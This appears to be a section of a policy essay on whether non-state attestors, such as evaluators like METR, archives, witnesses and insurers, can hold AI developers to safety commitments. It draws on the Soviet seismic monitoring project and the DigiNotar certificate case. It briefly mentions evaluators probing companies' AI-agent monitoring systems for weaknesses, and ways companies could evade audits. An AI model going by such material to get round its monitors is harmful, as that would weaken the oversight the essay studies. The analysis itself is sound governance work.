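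The private phase lasted less than two years. In June 1987 NRDC and the Academy agreed to replace the three stations with five, each more than 1,000 kilometres from the test site. The Academy would staff them, and they would run during Soviet tests. In April 1988 a consortium of American research institutions and the US Geological Survey took over the American side with federal money, as NRDC had wanted from early on. According to *Comments Regarding Monitoring and Security Aspects of the Verification Protocols* (Cochran 1990), four of the new stations were working by that September. The 1974 treaty's verification rules later listed two of them, Arti and Obninsk, as places where the United States would measure Soviet tests.

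In *Советско-американский проект* ("The Soviet-American Project"), the Russian historians Amramina and Pilipenko conclude that non-governmental organisations can achieve what politicians cannot. They are only half right, because although NRDC got instruments into a place that American officials had never reached, the Central Committee gave permission and Congress paid to keep the stations there.

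### Learning enough without compulsion

The seismic project is encouraging for premise 1. NRDC had no power to compel anyone, yet it gathered data that no unclassified source had provided before. AI evaluators have also learned things by invitation. In early 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal systems for monitoring AI agents. That autumn, a METR employee and a colleague from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises exposed weaknesses that the companies had not known about. Such findings give a company a selfish reason to allow the next visit.

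The comparison fails because the evidence comes from different sources. Once NRDC's instruments were running, nobody could edit the ground vibrations that reached them from an explosion, whereas nearly everything an AI auditor wants to see is a file on the company's computers. The critic SE Gyges thinks that METR cannot be a real check on Anthropic and also doubts that it has enough people. METR has told reporters that it employs about 35, only some of whom evaluate models, while Anthropic employs thousands.

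The Kazakh stations also show how much a host gains by controlling the timing of monitoring. If they were off half the time, a secret test on a random day would have had an even chance of going unrecorded by them. Soviet officials knew exactly when the instruments were off, so they could have scheduled a test for one of those periods. Stations outside the country would still have detected a large explosion, though perhaps not a small or muffled one. An AI company that knows which weeks its monitoring records will be examined has the same advantage.

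Cochran's answer to the shutdowns also applies to AI. The project set out to show that scientists could detect unannounced tests, so it did not need to record the announced ones. *Soviet Atomic Test Expected Soon* (Los Angeles Times, 1987) reported that NRDC could predict each explosion from the shutdown orders, whereas the Soviet Union had previously not announced its tests at all. How much evidence is enough depends on the claim. Stations that shut down for every announced test cannot show that those tests stayed below 150 kilotons, but they can help show that there were no other tests.

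An auditor with access to test records and release dates can likewise confirm that a company tested each model before releasing it, without seeing everything else. The premise therefore holds for specific acts that leave records in several places. It is weak for claims that something never happened, such as that the company trained no undisclosed model, because the auditor would need to know where to look and the company could leave that place out of what it discloses.

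### Access after bad news

The Soviet Union could have expelled the Americans at any time and never did. But this supports premise 2 less than it appears to, because the project's findings mostly embarrassed the US government. Gorbachev wanted a test ban and needed to show that verification was no obstacle. He had most reason to withhold the size of Soviet tests, and his government switched off the instruments to keep that secret.

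One episode came closer to a test. In September 1987 three members of Congress visited the stations and, partly through NRDC's mediation, also saw a Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk that the United States considered illegal under the 1972 treaty on missile defences. They concluded that the radar would break the treaty if it came into operation, and called the building "shoddy". A leading Soviet scientist compared them to guests who go home and report that their hosts have dirty toilets, but the seismic project went ahead.

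Anthropic's treatment of METR is more direct evidence. On 8 May 2026 METR published its criticism of part of the company's February risk report. Anthropic still let METR evaluate Claude Opus 5.5 before the model's release in September, and gave it employee-like access in October. METR's November finding that progress had roughly doubled in speed was a harder case, but Anthropic did not veto it because it no longer had the power to. How METR fares in the next round of agreements will be better evidence than the November report.

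Anthropic did have a veto over the review that METR published a few weeks earlier, on 20 October, which METR had agreed to do before the new terms. According to Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, the company removed nothing and METR changed no conclusions. This is good evidence about one review but a poor guide to how a company generally behaves. If a company commissioned ten reviews and vetoed the three it disliked, the public would read seven, all free of redactions. If the evaluator logged the start of each engagement, readers could notice when a review never appeared.

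SE Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. Amodei had compared embedded evaluators to the government supervisors who work inside banks. Gyges replies that a bank can't send its supervisor away, whereas Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has over it. METR's staff know this, so they have a reason to be agreeable. Gyges ranks this objection below the charges that METR has too few people and too many social ties to the company, but it matters most for whether non-state attestors can last, because more staff and stricter conflict-of-interest rules would not remove it.

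METR can answer that it has published unwelcome findings while fully exposed to this pressure. Since October it has also been able to publish without Anthropic's approval, which was not settled when Gyges wrote. If Anthropic threw METR out after a hostile report, METR could say so publicly, and Anthropic would look as if it had something to hide.

A company rarely needs to revoke an attestor's access, though, because it can let the agreement expire. In 2026 Anthropic hired METR to investigate incidents in which Claude had mistakenly been given access to the open internet during security tests. The terms were generous. METR could read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents, and employees could share confidential information with it. But the initial agreement lasted eight weeks and could be extended only if both sides agreed. A company that lets such an agreement expire can say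 that the work was finished.

Gyges thinks Anthropic could have signed a contract that gave a real auditor enforceable powers. A company could do a version of this without the state. It could commit to a five-year term and agree to make a large payment to an evaluators' fund if it left early for any reason other than a serious breach of confidentiality. Courts would generally enforce the payment, though they are reluctant to force two parties to keep working together. The company could therefore still leave, but doing so would be expensive and conspicuous. This makes premise 2 plausible while the company gains from the arrangement, but no announced agreement yet shows what happens once it stops gaining.

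### Someone who acts: the browser makers

Website certificates provide an unusually clear precedent for Premise 3. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into DigiNotar, a Dutch certificate issuer, and created hundreds of fraudulent certificates, including one that worked for all of Google's sites. DigiNotar discovered the break-in in July and cancelled the false certificates it could find, but told neither the public nor the browser makers. In late August an Iranian user asked on a help forum about a warning from Google's Chrome browser, which had a built-in list of the keys that Google's own sites should use. Somebody had been intercepting the connections of roughly 300,000 people, almost all in Iran.

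Within days, Google, Mozilla and Microsoft released updates that made their browsers reject DigiNotar's certificates, though no law required them to. At the Dutch government's request, Mozilla at first made an exception for certificates the government relied on, but dropped it when investigators found that the intruder might have reached those too. DigiNotar had held an outside auditor's certificate throughout. A Dutch court declared the company bankrupt on 20 September, about three weeks after the first updates.

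Google's engineers then developed the transparency logs described earlier, and the browser makers used the same power to require their use. Since 30 April 2018, Chrome has rejected any newly issued certificate without proof of logging, and Apple introduced a similar rule later that year. In 2024 Google announced that Chrome would stop trusting new certificates from Entrust, a much larger company than DigiNotar. Nobody had broken into Entrust, but Google's reasons included a pattern of compliance failures and unkept promises to improve, so this was a case of private enforcement of voluntary commitments.

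Several conditions made this possible. A few browser makers stand between certificate companies and almost all of their customers. A false certificate is easy to recognise and harms the browser makers' own users. Websites can buy a replacement from another company within hours, so punishing one company doesn't disrupt the whole web. No group has all these advantages over AI developers.

| Who could act | What they could do | What holds them back |
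|---|---|---|
| Business customers | Cancel contracts, or make payment depend on a clean audit | Few can judge a safety finding, and switching models costs money |
| Insurers | Refuse cover or raise its price | Little history of losses to calculate from |
| Cloud providers | Stop hosting or selling a model | They earn money from the models and own shares in some developers |
| Staff | Refuse to work, leave, speak out | Jobs, shares in the company, confidentiality agreements |

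Cloud providers are in the position most like that of browsers. Amazon could require every model it sells through its Bedrock service to come with a logged safety policy and a current audit, just as Chrome requires proof of logging. But Amazon and Google have invested heavily in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI. Google also builds its own models, so if it removed a rival's model over a safety finding, the rival could plausibly complain of unfair competition. A published rule that applied to every model, including Google's, would be easier to defend than a decision about one company.

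Staff have forced companies to act before. In 2018 thousands of Google employees protested against a contract to analyse drone footage for the US military. Google let the contract lapse and published a pledge not to build AI for weapons, but it removed the pledge less than seven years later, in February 2025. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, then took him back within a week after more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. The employees had the power to change the company's course, but they used it to reverse an act of oversight.

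Insurers have a good record with physical dangers. American fire insurers supported Underwriters Laboratories from the 1890s because testing electrical goods reduced their claims. Insurers can also require private evidence as a condition of cover, so an insurer could ask for the Accord auditor's report even though the company doesn't have to publish it.

AI insurers' current requirements are much narrower. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, links its cover for AI agents to certification under its own standard, AIUC-1, which involves an outside audit and repeated technical tests. Armilla, which sells policies backed by underwriters at Lloyd's of London, assesses a customer's AI system before insuring against the system performing worse than expected. These products mainly serve businesses that use AI, and neither is designed to check whether a frontier developer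 has kept its published promises. Other insurers are withdrawing. Verisk, which writes the standard policy wording for much of the American market, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI in January 2026.

Insurance premiums also give developers little incentive to prevent rare disasters. If a failed audit convinces an insurer that the yearly chance of a $300 million claim has doubled from 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, the fair premium rises by $300,000, which a developer with billions in revenue would hardly notice. A refusal to insure would hurt the developer only if a customer, lender or landlord required cover.

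Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes METR's Ajeya Cotra, who read METR's November report alongside Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and thought that the company had already crossed the policy's threshold for "dramatic acceleration". This is one evaluator's reading of a disputed measurement, and Anthropic had redacted METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks. But even if everyone had agreed with her, no outsider had a rule for what to do next. Browser makers already had a way to respond to DigiNotar, because rejecting a certificate company was part of their ordinary work.

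Customers and insurers could write such rules in advance, but the rules would have to treat a missing audit at least as severely as a bad one. If an insurer charges $2 million more after a bad report and nothing more when there is no report, a company that expects a bad report can save $2 million by ending the audits. Stronger enforcement would then undermine premise 2. Chrome avoids this problem by rejecting any certificate that has no proof of logging, whatever the reason. Premise 3 is the weakest of the four at present, more because no one has committed to act than because no one has the power to.

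### Gag orders, seizures and lawsuits

Governments and companies can pressure an attestor in different ways, and logs, archives and auditors differ in how well they withstand it.

A gag order forbids someone to reveal information, sometimes including the order itself. In November 2007 the FBI served the Internet Archive with a national security letter, which demanded data about a user and barred the Archive from discussing the demand. The Archive sued with the help of two civil liberties groups, and the FBI withdrew the letter the following year. An auditor inside an AI company is more exposed to such orders, because it knows things about weapons and cyberattacks that a government might have good reason to keep secret. Each month it could publish a signed statement that no authority has restricted its reports, and stop when one does. Lawyers disagree about whether a court could compel the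 auditor to keep publishing the statement after it became false.

Seizure works badly against records that many people hold. In February 2008, a federal judge in California ordered WikiLeaks' main web address disabled at the request of the Swiss bank Julius Baer, whose documents the site had published. Copies stayed available at other addresses, and the judge withdrew the order about two weeks later. Similarly, a government that seized a tracker's server would leave every deposited copy and cosigned checkpoint in place.

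A government could do more harm by seizing witnesses' keys. With seven witnesses and a quorum of five, it would need to control three to split the log or to stop it by refusing to sign. If no country has more than two witnesses, no single government can do either. Seven witnesses therefore need to be in at least four countries, and in more if some governments tend to act together.

Lawsuits threaten the attestor's finances. A defendant in a libel case can win by showing that its statements were true, but only after paying for the defence. The company may also sue on grounds that don't depend on whether the statements were true. In 2023 X, formerly Twitter, sued the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a nonprofit that had reported on hateful posts, for breach of contract and for the way it had gathered data. In March 2024 a federal judge dismissed the case, writing that the suit was about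 punishing the defendants for their speech. An embedded evaluator has signed a much stricter contract than a website's terms of use, so a claim that it leaked a trade secret would be harder to dismiss. Insurance against legal costs and a contract that protects good-faith findings would help.

NRDC coped with pressure from its own government partly by dividing the work. When Soviet scientists could not visit the Nevada sites, Americans installed the instruments there without them. But NRDC could not have coped without the export licence.

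This leads to the objection that no attestor is non-state, because all of them depend on a state in ways that are easy to overlook. The FBI backed down only after the Internet Archive sued. One judge withdrew the order against WikiLeaks, and another dismissed the case against the Center for Countering Digital Hate. Likewise, only a court can enforce the clause that gives an evaluator the right to publish.

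The objection is right that non-state attestors depend on the state, but it applies less widely than it seems to. Courts and contract law are open to everyone, so a government could deny them to one auditor only by singling it out openly or by weakening protections that businesses also rely on. It could withdraw a licence or a grant more quietly. Dependence on the courts also varies by task. If a country's courts stopped enforcing contracts against a favoured AI company, embedded evaluation there would end, but libraries and witnesses in other countries could still prove what the company had promised, since they need no contract with it.

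### Texts need less than conduct

The four premises do not matter equally for every attestation.

| Premise | To attest the text of a public commitment | To attest conduct |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Learning enough | Hardly needed, because the text is public | Essential |
| 2. Continued access | Not needed | Essential |
| 3. Someone acts | Not needed for the attestation to be true | Not needed for truth, but needed if the company is to care |
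| 4. Withstanding pressure | Needed for at least one copy and enough witnesses | Needed for the particular body that has access |

The case that attestors can last without a state is strong for public commitments. Anyone can save a published policy, and many bodies can do so at once, which raises the survival figures given in the section on stability. Secret commitments are an exception, because the company must supply the text or its hash.

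Premise 3 affects both indirectly. An archive that nobody consults costs so little that one librarian may keep it going out of habit. Auditors cost millions, and if nobody acts on their findings, funders will eventually question what they are paying for, and companies will question what they gain.

### One commitment, three failures

Suppose that a developer publishes a safety policy in March 2027 and something goes wrong in July 2029. The policy promises to finish a named set of tests on every model before any customer uses it. A tracker logs the file's hash, and five of seven witnesses in four countries cosign the log's checkpoint. Two libraries keep the text. Every June an auditor with access to the company's records reports whether the developer kept the promise over the past year. The auditor logs a hash of the full report, publishes a redacted version, and sets each finding to expire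 after 12 months.

| Failure | The promise | Findings up to June 2029 | Conduct after June 2029 |
|---|---|---|---|
| The auditor closes | Still provable | Still readable, but nobody can answer questions about them | Unattested until the company admits a successor |
| The company ends access | Still provable | Unaffected | Unattested, and the last finding expires in June 2030 |
| A government forbids publication | Still provable from copies abroad | Published reports survive abroad. An unpublished one survives only as a hash | The auditor may know the answer and be unable to give it |

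If the auditor closes, the damage depends on what the contract said about its working papers. They contain the developer's secrets, so the developer will probably ask for their return or destruction unless it has already agreed to a successor. Without them, a new auditor can begin new audits in 2030 but cannot re-examine the finding for 2028. A developer that has made only a voluntary promise can also choose not to replace the auditor. By contrast, when the accounting firm Arthur Andersen collapsed in 2002, its clients listed on American stock exchanges had to find other auditors because the law requires them to publish audited accounts.

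If the company ends access, the existing log entries don't change, and the expiry dates let any reader in July 2030 see that no current finding exists, whatever explanation the company gives. Without expiry dates, the company could go on citing the June 2029 report for years. The auditor could also log a statement that its access ended on a certain date, if its contract allows one. None of this shows whether the company still tests its models. A customer whose contract requires a current finding could cancel, and at that point the argument depends on premise 3 rather than premise 2.

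A ban on publication is the hardest failure to interpret. Suppose the auditor finishes its report on 20 June 2029, logs the hash the next day, and is ordered on 1 July not to publish. Outsiders know that a report exists and that it predates the order, but not whether it was favourable. If the order had come before the auditor logged anything, they might not know that there was a report, and could mistake the silence for a delay by the company. A monthly statement that no authority has interfered would help them tell a ban from a delay. Witnesses in the other countries can keep signing for the log, although a tracker in the same country as the auditor might have to stop adding records. If the government lifted the ban in 2035, the hash would show whether the published report was the one the auditor had logged in 2029.
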